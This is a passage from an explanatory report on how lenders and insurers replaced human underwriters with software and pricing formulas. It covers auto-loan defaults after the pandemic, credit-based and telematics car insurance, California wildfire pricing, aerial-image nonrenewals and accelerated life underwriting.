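Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because lenders tend to automate the easy decisions and send the doubtful ones to a credit analyst. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which automation suddenly became more common. This happened at 720 at Nissan's lender, and at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's.

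Khoei compared loans just above and just below the three cut-offs, using about 180,000 loans from before and after the pandemic began. For example, suppose software decides 50 of every 100 applications at a score of 719 and 60 of every 100 at 720. Borrowers at the two scores should be almost identical. If 0.5 more loans per 100 default at 720, and the ten additional automated decisions explain the difference, then automation raised the default rate of those ten loans by 5 percentage points.

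Before the pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly between automated and human-approved loans. This is consistent with the experiment, in which the software's advantage was smallest among borrowers with good credit. After the pandemic began, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely than human-approved ones to default within a year, and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

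These estimates are suspiciously large, given that only 2.7 percent of all the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within three years. A gap of 14.3 points is still possible, because the estimate applies only to the few loans that would have gone to a person if the borrower's score had been slightly lower. But those loans would have to be far riskier than others with nearly the same scores. Khoei's figures imply that the method multiplies a difference of about 0.8 points at the cut-offs by roughly 18. It would multiply any other small difference between the two sides by just as much.

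One such difference could be the terms of the loans. After the pandemic began, automated loans were larger and longer than human-approved ones. Khoei attributes this to analysts becoming more cautious. Government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores, and analysts could recognise this and anticipate layoffs in the hardest-hit industries. But she infers this from the loans and didn't observe how analysts decided. If the two lenders had chosen to offer more generous terms to everyone above the cut-offs, the data could look much the same.

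Khoei also compared entire lenders. After the pandemic began, three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that had automated almost everything, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, than at those that used both people and software, such as Toyota's and Honda's. The increase came mainly from borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. The size of this estimate is more believable, given an average three-year default rate of 4.7 percent. However, the lenders differ in many ways besides underwriting, and there are so few that one or two with unrelated problems could affect the result.

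The gap near the cut-offs narrowed within about three years, probably because lenders updated their models with new data. Khoei says they couldn't do this sooner because they had to wait for borrowers to repay or default, and because a regulator typically had to approve major changes, although she cites no rule requiring this approval. But automated lenders raised their interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points after the pandemic began, so they could evidently change some settings without retraining the model.

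### Paying for underwriters in good years

In a conference poster, Khoei describes people as a safeguard for times when a model's training data no longer resemble the world. On this view, a lender pays underwriters every year as a form of insurance, and in most years it gets nothing back.

We can estimate roughly when that would be worthwhile. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a year, each default costs it $10,000, and underwriters cost $40 more per loan than software, or $40,000 more a year. If underwriters prevent 2.6 defaults per 100 loans in a crisis, they save $260 per loan, or $520,000 over a crisis that affects two years of lending. The lender then saves money overall if such a crisis happens more often than once every 13 years.

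That calculation assumes that people and software do equally well in normal times. In Jansen and colleagues' experiment, human decisions cost the lender about $480 a loan. At that cost, underwriters who saved $260 a loan in a crisis would lose the lender money even in a permanent crisis, though they might save more than $260 among such risky borrowers.

Competition should also affect these two lenders differently. The average loan in Khoei's data was about $31,000, so an extra $40 is just over 0.1% of the loan, and rivals can't take many customers with a saving that small. A $480 disadvantage on a $17,800 loan is much harder to pass on to borrowers without losing them to rivals. Insurance of this kind can therefore survive many quiet years in lending to people with good credit, but probably not in lending to people with bad credit, where Khoei thinks it is most useful.

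The lenders' behaviour fits the first half of this. Each lender automated a nearly constant share of its loans from 2018 to 2022. Nissan's lender still used people for more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank used them for all of its loans. These lenders had kept their underwriters through roughly a decade of economic growth after the financial crisis.

But we don't know that the mixed lenders kept their analysts as insurance. Khoei suggests other reasons. Analysts handle dealers' requests and sales that bundle a loan with insurance or servicing, and they call the dealer when an application contains contradictory information. Several of the mixed lenders also belong to carmakers, which may accept slightly higher lending costs if it helps them sell cars.

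A lender that gives up its underwriters can't easily get them back in an emergency. When the pandemic began, lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to take over the work. Even lenders that used both software and underwriters moved only 2.6 percent of their loans from software to people after it began. Their underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to train.

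Lenders did have a cheaper way to protect themselves, since a manager could tighten the rules for every applicant at once. Khoei cites research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz on online small-business lenders, which reduced or stopped lending in March 2020 when their models became unreliable. A few people can do this without reading any applications, but they will also turn away many borrowers who would have repaid.

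### When people can adjust the model

In the studies so far, either a person or software decided each application. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested a combination of the two in *Machine plus man*. The lenders were companies that let business customers buy now and pay later, and they used another firm's scoring model to decide how much credit to allow. The researchers worked with that firm to add a slider that let lenders adjust the model's score, and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the lenders.

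The adjustments seem to have helped. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when lenders departed from the model's recommended credit limit, late payments subsequently fell by more and customers placed larger orders. A supplier that deals with a customer every month may well know things that a scoring firm doesn't. The experiment randomised which lenders got the slider, but those lenders chose when to use it, so they may have saved it for the cases they knew most about, as one would want a reviewer to do.

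More recent research suggests when human review of AI decisions helps. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines an online lender to small businesses whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision drew on information that is hard to record as data, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' study had a strong conflict of interest and little extra information apart from what dealers told them.

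The instructions reviewers get may matter too. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers received AI recommendations. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the recommendations than when they accepted them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Questioning each recommendation takes longer than accepting it, so this kind of review costs more.

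## Car insurance: credit-based scores and driving data

American car insurers, like car lenders, now let formulas make most decisions about individual customers. But insurers have to file their formulas with state regulators, and rivals can read the filings. Some states also ban insurers from using certain kinds of data, which lets us study what happens when no competitor may use a variable that predicts claims.

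### From a few classes to a formula

Under the older system, an agent recorded a driver's details, and an underwriter decided whether to accept the driver and in which class. Common classes were "preferred", "standard" and "nonstandard", the last for people with poor records. Drivers in the same class paid much the same price if they had similar cars and lived in the same area. An underwriter could notice things that the price list ignored, but this required someone to read the file. *Notes on Risk Classification*, an unreviewed working paper posted by an association of actuaries, cites replacing such a system with a plan that uses many variables as an example of a change that cuts an insurer's costs.

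*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) summarises the formula that insurers use now. They multiply a base rate by factors for the driver, the car, the location, the driver's record of claims and credit, and the amount of coverage, then add a charge for overheads and profit.

Suppose the base rate is $300 for six months. The factors are 1.2 for a young driver, 0.9 for a car that is cheap to repair, 1.1 for a busy area, 0.8 for a clean record and 1.25 for extra coverage. Multiplying the base rate by these factors gives $356, and a $40 charge brings the price to $396. If the driver had an accident and poor credit, the record factor might be 1.3 instead of 0.8, and the price would be $619.

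Every state except Wyoming requires insurers to publish their pricing rules. In most states the insurance commissioner also has to approve them, according to Jin and Vasserman's 2019 draft. An underwriter who took $50 off the price because an applicant seemed careful would break the published rule. These requirements therefore leave little room for individual judgment about prices, although they don't require software. They also don't explain when formulas replaced underwriters' judgment, because states regulated insurance rates long before insurers had the computers to use so many variables.

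### One price against 131

Insurers adopted detailed formulas at very different speeds. In 2004 Brian Sullivan, editor of the newsletter Auto Insurance Report, described in Insurance Observer a study by InsurQuote and McKinsey of insurers' price filings in Illinois. For one sample customer, Nationwide's rules produced a single price. Progressive asked more questions and had 131 prices for people Nationwide's rules did not distinguish from that customer. In another comparison, Progressive had 76 prices where State Farm had one.

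Sullivan expected the insurers with simple formulas to suffer from adverse selection. State Farm had recently lost billions while trying to gain customers with low prices. Progressive's revenue grew by 17 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, while its claims and expenses averaged only 93.7 percent of premiums.

Sullivan inferred from the companies' results that detailed pricing led to higher profit. InsurQuote and McKinsey had not formally concluded this, and Progressive may have been better managed in other ways too. The damage to Progressive's rivals was also slow. Sullivan had placed State Farm among the laggards, but in 2024 it was still the largest American car insurer, with Progressive second. State Farm had time to improve its pricing before it lost its position.

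Sullivan had allowed for this, because he thought well-known brands and customers' inertia would protect weak insurers for a while. The share of customers who shopped around rose from 36 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 2003, so the protection was shrinking, but it was still considerable a decade later. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver in their 2012–2016 data passed up about $284 a year by not switching insurers.

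### How credit scores spread

A credit-based insurance score uses a person's credit record to predict insurance claims instead of missed loan payments. Two drivers of the same age with the same car and no accidents can get different prices because one has paid bills late. According to Cather, car insurers began using these scores in the 1990s, and the practice spread rapidly. Sullivan wrote in 2004 that nothing on the horizon was likely to have as much impact, and *Notes on Risk Classification* later called their use nearly universal.

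Rivals could copy credit-based pricing fairly easily because credit bureaus sell the same records to any insurer. A rival still had to work out how strongly the records predicted claims, and Cather notes that insurers treat the details of their pricing strategies as trade secrets. Once most insurers used credit scores, the scores gave none of them much of an advantage, but an insurer that didn't use them risked adverse selection.

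### Measuring how people drive

Driving data can add a lot to an insurer's predictions because accidents are rare. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data made a liability claim about once in ten years, so a few years without a claim is weak evidence of safe driving. A device in the car can record hundreds of hard stops over the same period. Progressive found that drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73 percent more likely to have an accident. In 2015 Dave Pratt, who ran Progressive's usage-based insurance, told Carrier Management that driving data predicted losses more than twice as well as traditional variables, though he was promoting a product.

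Progressive began experimenting with such devices, known as telematics, in the early 2000s. Claims Journal (2004) reported that Progressive was extending a pilot called TripSense to 5,000 customers in Minnesota, with discounts of up to 25 percent. Drivers had to unplug the device and connect it to a home computer to send in their data. By 2008 mobile data had become cheap enough for the device to send the data itself. Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, collected the dates on which the main insurers launched their programmes.

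| Insurer | First launch | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 2008, in 6 states | 43 states by 2012 |
| Allstate | December 2010, in Illinois | 47 states by 2014 |
| State Farm | 2011 | 45 states by 2014 |
| The Hartford and Liberty Mutual | 2012 | |

Jin and Vasserman warn that such dates can be up to four years too early because insurers ran trials before offering a full programme.

Progressive's patents on this kind of insurance help explain why rivals waited. A 2011 law made patents easier to challenge, and Progressive's opponents used the new procedure to overturn the main ones. By 2017, insurers with over 60 percent of the market offered monitoring, but far fewer drivers had accepted it. Two surveys in 2014 found that about 9 percent of adult drivers in eligible states took part, while a consultancy that Jin and Vasserman cite put monitoring at under 4 percent of the market that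 year.

### Who volunteers, and how they drive

Jin and Vasserman studied a driver-monitoring programme at a large, unnamed insurer, using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states. New customers could plug in a device for up to six months that recorded mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking. Those who did got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6 percent, and their scores then raised or lowered their price at each renewal. Only about 10 to 20 percent completed the programme.

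These drivers made fewer claims than others during the first six months. They might have been safer drivers all along, or driven more carefully because of the device. To separate the two explanations, Jin and Vasserman followed the same drivers after monitoring ended. The drivers' claims rose relative to those of people who had never taken part, which implies that monitoring had reduced their claims by about 30 percent. This change in behaviour explained 64 percent of the original difference.

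The rest seems to reflect who volunteered. In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers who had completed the programme made 22 percent fewer claims than those who hadn't. Among them, the fifth with the best scores made 60 percent fewer claims than drivers outside the programme, and the fifth with the worst scores made 40 percent more.

Monitoring everybody would not necessarily produce a 30 percent improvement. Jin and Vasserman point out that the volunteers may have been the people who found it easiest to drive more carefully.

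In theory, a voluntary programme can end up covering nearly everyone. Once the safest drivers have volunteered, the insurer can infer that the others are riskier and charge them more. The safest of the remaining drivers then have a reason to volunteer, and the process repeats. This didn't happen, partly because people disliked being watched. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have needed to gain $93 to accept monitoring. Competition also protected those who refused, since they could switch insurers if their price rose. The most profitable surcharge in their model was only 2.7 percent, and the insurer charged none.

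Jin and Vasserman also estimate the programme's yearly effect on the whole market, averaged over all drivers. Per driver, consumers gained the equivalent of $11.60, the insurer gained $7.90 and its rivals lost $6.20. Nearly two-thirds of the $13.30 net gain came from safer driving. The rivals lost because the insurer could now recognise some of their best potential customers and offer them lower prices.

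### How long the first insurer's lead lasts

A monitoring score, unlike a credit record, belonged to the insurer that had collected it. A rival without the data couldn't tell which drivers it could profitably offer a lower price. This made the safest drivers very profitable for the insurer that had their scores, even though they got the largest discounts. Reimers and Shiller report from a 2014 filing that Progressive paid about $31 in claims for every $100 in premiums from the safest group in its monitoring programme. The industry average was about $64.

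But a rival can monitor those drivers again. Reimers and Shiller use a simple model to show how much the first insurer's head start is then worth. Suppose a good driver costs $400 a year to insure and an average driver costs $600. While monitored, the good driver can avoid all accidents through extra effort, which the driver finds as unpleasant as losing $500 a year. If no other insurer offers monitoring, the first one can stop monitoring after a year, keep charging this driver $600 and make $200 a year.

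Now suppose rivals offer monitoring and compete until they make no profit. A driver who switches makes the $500 effort again for a year but pays no premium, because there are no claims to cover. After that, the driver pays $400 a year. Switching therefore takes $500 worth of effort to save $400 in premiums, which leaves the driver $100 worse off. The first insurer can charge extra worth up to $100 in today's money before the driver gains by switching. If the driver values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, that is only $10 a year.

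If the effort cost less than $400, even that advantage would disappear, because all insurers would monitor all the time to prevent accidents. Drivers would then lose nothing by switching, and old data would be worthless.

The evidence fits a temporary lead. In Reimers and Shiller's data, the first insurer to offer monitoring in a state increased its profits, but later ones did not significantly increase theirs. The first insurer's extra profit fell once four or five companies offered monitoring, though time alone didn't reduce it. The published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), also concludes that new entrants eroded the innovators' early profits. Insurers that copied the programme may only have avoided further losses.

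Reimers and Shiller also found that each additional insurer offering monitoring reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6 percent. Given how few people took part, participants would have had to halve their risk to produce that reduction. That is hard to believe, because the programmes often monitored drivers for only a few weeks or months. If more people enrolled than the estimate assumes, the effect on each of them would be smaller.

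### What if insurers had to share the scores?

A law could remove the first insurer's advantage by requiring it to share its scores with rivals. Jin and Vasserman simulated such a law and compared it with both the prices the insurer actually charged and the prices that would have maximised its profit. Dollar amounts are per driver per year.

| | Actual prices | Profit-maximising prices | Scores shared with rivals |
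|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for accepting monitoring | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Drivers monitored, as a share of the market | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring insurer's profit | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Rivals' profit | $149.20 | $138.20 | $147.10 |
| Drivers' gain compared with actual prices | | $4.70 | $2.20 |

If scores were shared, rivals would offer good drivers lower prices at renewal. The first insurer would then earn less from the drivers it had monitored, so it would pay them less to take part. Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing would leave drivers worse off, but only relative to profit-maximising prices that the insurer didn't charge. Drivers would be slightly better off than under its actual prices. The simulation also assumes that rivals don't start their own monitoring programmes, although several insurers already had.

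Driving data may become easier to buy without any such law. A newspaper column, Ross's *Every day, data collectors learn more about us than we suspect*, recounts a New York Times report about carmakers that shared driving data with insurers. A man in Seattle, whose premium had risen 21 percent, learned that the data broker LexisNexis had a 258-page report on his driving. One case doesn't show how many insurers use such data. But if brokers sell driving data as widely as credit records, no insurer will keep a lead for long. Monitoring would also do less for safety, because people who don't know an insurer is watching have no reason to drive more carefully.

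### Paying to sort drivers

*Notes on Risk Classification* objects that credit scores raise the cost of insurance without preventing accidents. Insurers pay for the data and for complying with the rules for handling it, and few people would claim that the scores change how anyone drives.

Suppose there are 500 drivers who cost $900 a year to insure and 500 who cost $1,100. Without credit scores, every insurer charges $1,000. A score costs $5 per driver and separates the two groups. The first insurer to buy scores can charge the safer drivers $905 and attract all of them, so the others have to buy scores too. Once they all do, safer drivers pay $905 and riskier ones pay $1,105. Together, the drivers pay $5,000 a year more than before for the same number of accidents. Like the traders who bought faster connections, each insurer had a good reason to buy the scores, but they all ended up with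 higher costs.

Insurers can reply that the safer drivers had been paying $100 a year towards other people's accidents. This is a claim about fairness, which the lack of any effect on accidents doesn't refute. But the working paper argues that income, location and credit scores are correlated, so restricting the use of such variables probably reduces inequality more than the standard theory suggests.

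Economists also defend accurate pricing because it can keep low-risk customers from going without insurance. That defence is weaker for car insurance, because the law requires most drivers to buy liability coverage. Jin and Vasserman found that monitoring increased the amount of coverage people bought by only 0.28 percent.

The objection applies less to driving data. The working paper itself counts usage-based insurance among the variables that can reduce accidents, because drivers can lower their premiums by driving more safely.

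### Where no insurer may use credit scores

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow car insurers to use credit history to set prices. In the example, a ban would return everyone's price to $1,000. Safer drivers would pay $95 more than they did with the scores, riskier drivers would pay $105 less, and nobody would pay for the data. No insurer would lose its safer customers because it lacked the scores.

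National insurers do business in these states without credit scores while using them elsewhere. They clearly can manage without the scores, so they need them in other states because their competitors have them. The bans don't show that an insurer could give up credit scores on its own where rivals still use them.

The effect of a ban on what people pay is harder to measure. States differ in traffic, repair costs, lawsuits and required coverage, and California restricts other variables too, so we learn little by comparing average premiums. A ban could also raise some drivers' premiums and lower others' by hundreds of dollars while leaving the average almost unchanged. Insurers can restore some of the price differences by giving more weight to permitted variables that are correlated with credit. The best evidence would come from following the same drivers' premiums before and after a state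 changed its rules.

Bans can also lead insurers to avoid customers instead of charging them more. *Notes on Risk Classification* describes this response to limits on pricing by location. A regulator can order an insurer to accept everyone who applies, but it can't easily make the insurer advertise or appoint agents in areas that are expensive to insure. Credit records are harder to use this way, because an insurer knows where a neighbourhood is but not the credit record of each resident.

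Some states also prohibited or delayed driving-data programmes. Reimers and Shiller used these rules to check whether monitoring caused the changes they had found, since insurers might have launched first in states where profits were about to rise anyway. A delay imposed by a regulator is less likely to depend on an insurer's prospects. The results supported their earlier findings. In a state that kept the programmes out, no insurer was at a competitive disadvantage for lacking one, but drivers missed any improvement in safety, a drawback that banning credit scores does not have.

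### What people still do in car insurance

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, car insurance underwriters now mostly follow a program's recommendation. The important human decisions concern the formula. People choose which variables to test, decide how quickly to introduce new prices, and defend the formula to regulators. In 2004, few executives had experience building such a system, according to Sullivan. Agents still advise many customers on how much coverage to buy, and insurers' staff still assess claims after accidents.

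State regulators provide another kind of human review. Insurers' filings often run to thousands of pages, and insurers can face delays when they want to change them. The law requires this review, which covers the pricing formula once instead of every driver, so the cost per customer is small for a large insurer.

Managers still had some influence over prices at the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied. The researchers attribute the programme's actual discounts partly to regulatory pressure and to managerial and organisational limits. If their model is right, a larger initial discount and less generous renewal prices would have raised the insurer's profit by almost a third. The insurer kept its less profitable prices and still remained a major company.

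## Home insurance: wildfire pricing in California

California home insurers, like car insurers, have to file their pricing formulas with the state. In 2021 the largest home insurers measured wildfire risk in very different ways, so researchers can use their filings to study what happens to firms that don't adopt the best available model. This evidence compares better and worse models rather than software and people. Most of the insurers with worse models stayed in business, but they charged high prices in dangerous areas or stopped selling there.

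### Pricing by zone or by property

Insurers traditionally priced wildfire risk by broad area, such as a ZIP code, so owners of safe homes paid as much for fire risk as owners of homes on brushy slopes nearby. An insurer that scores each property can charge the owners of safe homes less, which exposes rivals that price by area to adverse selection.

A property's wildfire risk score can reflect the slope of the land, the vegetation and how close the home is to areas that embers could blow from. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible years of fires to estimate the average yearly loss for each building, accounting for the building's age and materials.

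However, a score for an individual property isn't always more informative than a zone. Boomhower and colleagues measured how much of the variation in homes' expected fire losses each insurer's categories explained. Allstate scored individual properties but grouped them into about 100 classes, which explained 18 percent of the variation. USAA's territories, based on ZIP codes, explained 43 percent, and State Farm's grid of one-kilometre squares explained 82 percent.

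### What six insurers charged

Boomhower and colleagues used the public filings to reconstruct the pricing formulas of six large insurers, which together had 45 percent of the market. They applied these formulas to about 100,000 houses in areas with significant wildfire risk, using the data company CoreLogic's estimates of each home's expected fire loss. They assumed the same type of customer and coverage throughout, so differences in price came from the home and the insurer.

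The five insurers that operated statewide charged similar average prices, around $2,400 a year. But the six insurers' highest and lowest prices for the same home differed by almost $1,500 on average.

The researchers then estimated how much each insurer's price rose when expected fire losses rose by a dollar. They calculated that the increase should be between $1.00 and $1.18. Up to 18 cents of that pays for the capital an insurer needs in case many homes burn in the same year.

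| Insurer | How it classified fire risk | Variation in expected loss explained | Price increase per extra $1 of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | One-kilometre squares | 82% | $1.10 |
| Liberty Mutual | Territories based on ZIP codes | 47% | $2.46 |
| USAA | Territories based on ZIP codes | 43% | $2.17 |
| Allstate | Property risk scores | 18% | $2.87 |
| Nationwide | Property risk scores | 16% | $3.42 |

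The sixth insurer, AAA of Southern California, had too few risk classes for a reliable estimate of its price increase.

State Farm's prices rose about as fast as its costs, while the other insurers' prices rose at least twice as fast. In the more dangerous classes, Allstate charged roughly enough to cover a home riskier than 90 percent of the homes in the class, and Nationwide charged more. An insurer would price this way if it expected to attract the riskiest homes in each class.

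State Farm also used a catastrophe model, so its prices might track CoreLogic's estimates partly because the two models resemble each other. But Boomhower and colleagues found similar patterns when they used public data from the US Forest Service instead. They also considered whether the other insurers were more cautious or had higher capital costs, but thought this explanation unlikely. Their study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

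### The winner's curse in a pricing game

The researchers couldn't see which insurer covered which house, so they couldn't measure adverse selection directly. They simulated it with a pricing game in which State Farm competed against one other insurer at a time and each homeowner chose the cheaper policy.

The rival won about half of the homes, but those homes were riskier. By the researchers' approximation, homes that Allstate won had expected fire losses about 50 percent higher than homes that looked the same to Allstate but went to State Farm. Converting their logarithmic estimates exactly gives 68 percent for Allstate, 55 percent for USAA, 48 percent for Liberty Mutual and 39 percent for Nationwide. The game used the insurers' filed prices, so their high prices in dangerous areas had not fully protected them.

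These figures probably overstate the real effect, because homeowners don't always switch to the cheapest insurer. When the researchers assumed that switching was as unpleasant as losing $500, Allstate's disadvantage fell to about 23 percent and Liberty Mutual's to 13 percent. Customers cancelled only about 8 percent of policies a year.

### Why some insurers kept the weaker model

Before 2013, no large insurer in California's regulated market used an outside company's wildfire ratings to set prices or decide whom to insure. By 2019, insurers with about 68 percent of the market used some form of wildfire rating, but many of these ratings were still coarse.

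A state-of-the-art wildfire model costs millions of dollars a year to license. An insurer that uses one also has to hire specialists, train its agents and persuade the regulator that the new prices are justified. California's rules make it hard to avoid this work by copying a rival's approved prices.

Most of these costs don't depend on the number of customers. If a model costs $5 million a year, an insurer with 100,000 homes in dangerous areas pays $50 per home, while one with 5,000 pays $1,000. The smaller insurer may lose less by avoiding those areas than by buying the model. A larger market share can also make better information more valuable in Boomhower and colleagues' theoretical model. This would explain why competition hasn't pushed every insurer to adopt the best model, even though car insurers quickly copied their rivals' use of credit scores.

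### How price limits led to withdrawal

An insurer with a weak model can protect itself by charging more, if the regulator allows it. Boomhower and colleagues give formulas for how much more it may need to charge.

Suppose the expected fire losses of homes in an area are spread evenly between $0 and $600. If no insurer can tell the homes apart, competition sets the price at $300. Then suppose one insurer with a fifth of the customers gets a model that perfectly predicts each home's expected losses, and homeowners switch only if they save more than $50. That insurer can undercut the others on the safest three-quarters of homes. According to the formulas, the other insurers must charge about $529 to break even, and the average homeowner pays about $494. This is an extreme case, since competition between several well-informed insurers would lower prices.

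If the regulator caps the other insurers' premiums at $400, they lose an average of about $70 on each policy they still sell, so they would do better to leave the area.

California limited prices in two main ways. An insurer that asked to raise its overall rates by more than 6.9 percent was more likely to face an expensive public hearing, and many of the 636 requests from 2008 to 2023 were for almost exactly 6.9 percent. Insurers also couldn't use catastrophe models to justify higher overall rates, only to charge some homes more than others. They had to justify overall increases using their average catastrophe claims over at least 20 years.

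An average over many years understates current losses when losses are rising. Wildfire losses in California averaged about $0.4 billion a year from 1999 to 2008 and almost $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2018. The 20-year average was therefore about $0.7 billion, roughly 30 percent below the average for the second decade.

In 2021, Allstate and Nationwide weren't offering new policies to most homes with risk scores above 30 out of 100. State Farm accepted many more of them. Homeowners whom regular insurers refused could turn to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which provides basic coverage. In 2020 it had 2.5 percent of the market statewide but 20.4 percent in the fifth of ZIP codes with the highest wildfire risk.

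Despite its better information, State Farm stopped accepting new business in 2023 and later announced that it would not renew 72,000 policies when their terms ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Farm reaches deal to keep 17% hike in home insurance rates* (2026). Large losses and limits on overall prices can drive an insurer out of the market even if it knows which homes are risky. Meredith Fowlie, one of the researchers, stressed in LAist's *Economists say the 'winner's curse' is another reason* that the winner's curse was only one of several causes of high prices.

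### California's new rules on catastrophe models

Since January 2025, California has let insurers use catastrophe models to justify their overall rates. They can also include in those rates the cost of reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy against their own losses. Insurers now benefit more from having a catastrophe model than they did under the old rules.

In return, insurers must choose one of three commitments. They can raise their market share in high-risk areas to 85 percent of their statewide share, increase the number of policies they write in those areas by 5 percent, or increase their number of policies by 5 percent by taking customers from the FAIR Plan.

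The early results are disputed. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports a count by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which found that insurers had promised 12,189 new policies and had requested or obtained $571 million in rate increases. Only five of the ten companies seeking increases had committed to selling more policies, though some of the others said they already met the 85 percent target. The state insurance department called the count "incomplete and premature" but had not published its own.

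Farmers, one of California's largest home insurers, expects its new pricing plan to add several thousand policies in distressed areas over two years, with an average price increase of 1.5 percent. Farmers Insurance (2026) also reported that its new business in those areas had grown by nearly 10 percent in a year. But Farmers never stopped selling new home policies in California, so its experience is weak evidence of whether the rules will bring back insurers that stopped.

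Boomhower and colleagues suggest that giving all insurers better risk information could lower prices and keep more insurers in the market. In the example above, if the less-informed insurers learn whether each home is in the safer or riskier half, the formulas imply that the average price falls from about $494 to $358, because those insurers can now compete for the safer homes. That is still above the $300 that homeowners paid when no insurer had the model, so in this theory, sharing the information mainly reduces the harm caused by only one insurer having it. The gain also depends on how much it costs to provide the information.

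### Dropping homes because of aerial images

Insurers also use photographs from drones, aircraft and satellites to decide whether to keep insuring a home. Lisa Calderon, a California legislator, said at a hearing published by CalMatters that these images increasingly replace in-person inspections. Insurers say the images are safer because nobody climbs onto a roof, and less intrusive because nobody enters the home, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Residential property insurance images* (2026).

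SlashGear's *Insurance Companies Are Using Drone Images To Cancel Customers' Policy Renewals* describes a homeowner in Modesto, California, whose insurer refused to renew her policy because of a "substantial increase in hazards" around her property. The insurer, CSAA, denied using a drone but confirmed using aerial images. Another insurer gave a homeowner in Austin, Texas, two months to trim her trees.

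California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, said his department had investigated many complaints about flawed images that led to wrongful cancellations or nonrenewals. In several cases, insurers had misjudged the condition of roofs from imprecise photographs, according to Insurify's *California May Limit How Insurers Can Use Aerial Photos of Policyholders’ Homes*. *New California Law Protects Homeowners From Losing Insurance* (Alin, 2026) also describes insurers citing mould or algae that had never existed. These complaints don't show how often images mislead insurers, or whether inspectors make fewer mistakes.

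States have begun to regulate insurers' use of aerial images. Since July 2026, Indiana has required insurers that decline to renew a policy solely because of these images to tell the homeowner how to request them. According to NCOIL's *Indiana Aerial Image Law* (2026), the images can't be more than two years old, and the homeowner must have a way to appeal and at least 60 days to fix the problem. An insurer can avoid these requirements by giving a second reason for the nonrenewal.

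A Georgia law that takes effect in January 2027 covers any cancellation or nonrenewal that relies on aerial or satellite images. Insurers must provide access to date-stamped images less than a year old, explain how to appeal, and allow 60 days for repairs (Rabb, 2026, *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1*). From 2028, California will require insurers to identify the specific risk behind any nonrenewal, whether or not they used images, give the homeowner a chance to fix it, and provide 90 days' notice.

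These protections do not require a person to check an image before the insurer acts on it. A California bill, AB 1559, comes closer. It would let homeowners who lose coverage because of an aerial image request an in-person inspection, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Insurers may have little reason to offer such inspections voluntarily. Suppose an insurer plans to drop 20 homes because of aerial images, one of the images is misleading, and an inspection costs $150. Inspecting every home would cost $3,000 and save one good customer. If that customer stayed for 12 years at $100 of profit a year, the insurer would gain $1,200. The homeowner may lose much more by being dropped, but the insurer doesn't bear that loss.

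Inspecting only the homes of owners who appeal is much cheaper. If three owners appeal, including the one whose home the insurer misjudged, the inspections cost $450 and are worth paying for. But this works only if that owner knows about the misleading image and appeals.

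## Life insurance without the medical exam

Some home insurers now check a roof from the air instead of sending an inspector, and many American life insurers check an applicant's records instead of requiring a medical exam. Lenders and car insurers mostly adopted software that predicted losses better than people had. But life insurers expected their new process to classify some applicants as lower risk than they were, and most allow for the extra deaths in their prices.

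### Skipping the exam and removing the underwriter

In full underwriting, an examiner measures the applicant and collects blood and urine, and the insurer may ask the applicant's doctor for a report. An underwriter then reads the file and either refuses the application or assigns a risk class, which determines the premium. *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Goehrke, 2023) reports that American insurers most often have four classes for people who don't use tobacco and two for people who do. Full underwriting can take up to a few months, according to *Accelerated Underwriting* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work.

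Accelerated underwriting waives the exam and the tests for applicants who seem healthy on other evidence. The insurer first checks whether the applicant's age and the size and type of policy qualify. It then compares the applicant's answers to health questions with outside records. In Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results*, all 27 insurers with such programmes routinely used prescription histories, driving records and an industry database of insurance applications. Most also used medical claims, electronic health records or past laboratory results at least occasionally, and over half used credit data. If the evidence is worrying or incomplete, the applicant has to take the exam.

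Waiving the exam leaves an insurer with less evidence, but an underwriter can still read the prescription history and make the decision, and at most insurers one does. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) covered 30 American insurers and divided their 2024 applications by the route they qualified for.

| Route | Share of applications | Approved applicants who bought the policy |
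|---|---|---|
| Full underwriting | 41% | 63% |
| Accelerated, with an underwriter | 47% | 78% |
| Accelerated, fully automated | 12% | 86% |

In Gen Re's survey, 59 percent of applications qualified for an accelerated route, up from 42 percent in the 2021 survey, but software alone handled only about a fifth of those. A smaller share skips the exam, because not every eligible applicant is accelerated. PartnerRe's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024) reports that an average of 38 percent were. If that rate applied to the insurers Gen Re surveyed, about 22 of every 100 applicants would avoid the exam.

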